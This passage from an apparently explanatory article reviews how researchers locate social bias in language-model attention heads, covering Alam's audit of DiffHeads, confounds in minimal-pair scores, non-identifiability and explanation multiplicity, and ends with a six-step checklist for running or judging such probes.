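The opposite error, a false null, can occur when the mask is off. In one of Alam's early runs, another step in the analysis silently switched off the masking, and the results looked like a genuine null. Alam then checked before each run that the mask changed both the next-token probabilities (a Kullback–Leibler divergence above 0.0001) and the text. In a later run, the check itself switched the mask off just before the model started writing. The final version of the code therefore checks repeatedly during the run.

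### How much weight the audit can bear

Alam worked alone and labelled the 120 answers used to test the labelling rule. The rule agreed with those labels 87% of the time. For the audit, Alam selected heads using 60 questions, compared with 2,516 in the original study, and ran both models in a compressed 4-bit form that might affect individual heads. Han and colleagues didn't specify how many top-ranked heads to compare, so Alam chose 20.

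The role-play may matter as much as any of these differences. Han and colleagues found that 31.7% of Qwen's direct answers were unfair, far below the rates in Alam's tests. On one of Alam's question sets, removing the role-play lowered the rate from 96.7% to 18%. The two studies may therefore have examined partly different behaviour.

Han and colleagues don't appear to have replied yet. They could point to their results on BBQ, a test that Alam didn't repeat. The audit gives good reason to doubt that DiffHeads' scores identify heads that encode bias, but weaker evidence that masking the heads fails to reduce unfairness under the original conditions.

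The criticism also applies partly to methods based on minimal pairs. Length is not a problem for Jahan or for Yang and colleagues, because their paired texts have the same form. However, Alam argues that there is another confound. If only "he" and "she" differ, a head that responds to the pronoun for grammatical reasons looks the same as one that treats men and women unequally. Alam measured this kind of overlap only in DiffHeads, but the argument applies to any score that compares only the two pronouns.

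Changing the context as well as the pronoun can separate the two kinds of head. Let z be a head's contribution to the outcome. The researcher then calculates

[z(she, nurse) − z(he, nurse)] − [z(she, surgeon) − z(he, surgeon)]

A head that adds 2 for "she" and 0 for "he" in both contexts scores 2 − 2 = 0. A head that adds 2 for "she" with "nurse" and 2 for "he" with "surgeon" scores 2 − (−2) = 4, so it links gender to occupation.

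The criticism is also weaker against interventions than against rankings. If removing a head halves the difference between the advice given to a Muslim applicant and a Christian one, and removing matched random heads doesn't, then the head contributes to that difference, whatever its original score meant.

### When several explanations fit

The problem with the group word is an example of non-identifiability, which means incompatible explanations fit the same measurements equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Many different sets of components reproduced the same behaviour. Larger networks have far more candidates, so finding one set of heads that accounts for a bias doesn't show that it is the only one.

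An analysis can produce an explanation when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scans found apparent responses to photographs of people. In the paper's example, a simple classifier could partly predict the sentiment of film reviews from the internal vectors of an untrained BERT with random weights. The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised networks. Vig and colleagues had already done this for gender in GPT-2 and found almost no effect in the untrained copy.

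Even with a single trained model, reasonable choices of method can lead to contradictory conclusions. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran 15,840 versions of an analysis of how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The versions differed in such things as the kind of ablation and the measure of success, and every option came from published work. Fixed rules turned each result into a statement about where the behaviour is located and how many components it involves. To measure disagreement, Mahale calculated the probability that two versions give different statements:

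disagreement = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

where N is the number of versions, n is the number that give a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. If six of ten analyses point to late layers and four to early ones, the disagreement is 1 − (30 + 12) / 90, or 53%.

Only 7,561 of Mahale's versions produced a statement, and their disagreement was 73%. The most common statement was that the behaviour came from many components in early layers (41%), followed by a few components in late layers (28%). When Mahale compared only the locations of results of the same size, the disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random sets of connections. The analyses therefore carry real information, but any one of them might have given a different location with a different setting. Mahale tested only one model and one task.

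### A checklist for running or judging a probe

The order matters, since a failure at one step makes the later ones hard to interpret.

1. Confirm that the intervention took effect. Compare the next-token probabilities with and without it, report the size of the change, and repeat the check while the model is writing.

2. Run at least ten matched random controls, with the same number of heads from the same layers, and report the whole range. If the selected heads beat all ten, the p-value is still only 1/11, or 9%. Reaching 5% takes 19 sets. If the selection involved trying many options, test the final choice on new prompts.

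3. Include a positive control. For a minimal pair, blocking all attention to the term should remove the gap completely. If that works but removing a head has no effect, remove the head together with possible backups before calling it irrelevant.

4. Screen the quality of the output on the same prompts that measure the bias. Read a sample, count garbled and unclassifiable answers separately, and report how the result changes if they count as fair, as unfair or not at all.

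5. Vary the prompt and report the results for each version. A correlation over all the prompts together may come entirely from differences between them.

6. Break suspected confounds by experiment. If unfair answers tend to be short, get long unfair answers and short fair ones. If they tend to contain a group word, get fair answers that contain it too. Write down the expected result beforehand. Alam made four predictions on the assumption that the heads tracked length, and two of them failed.
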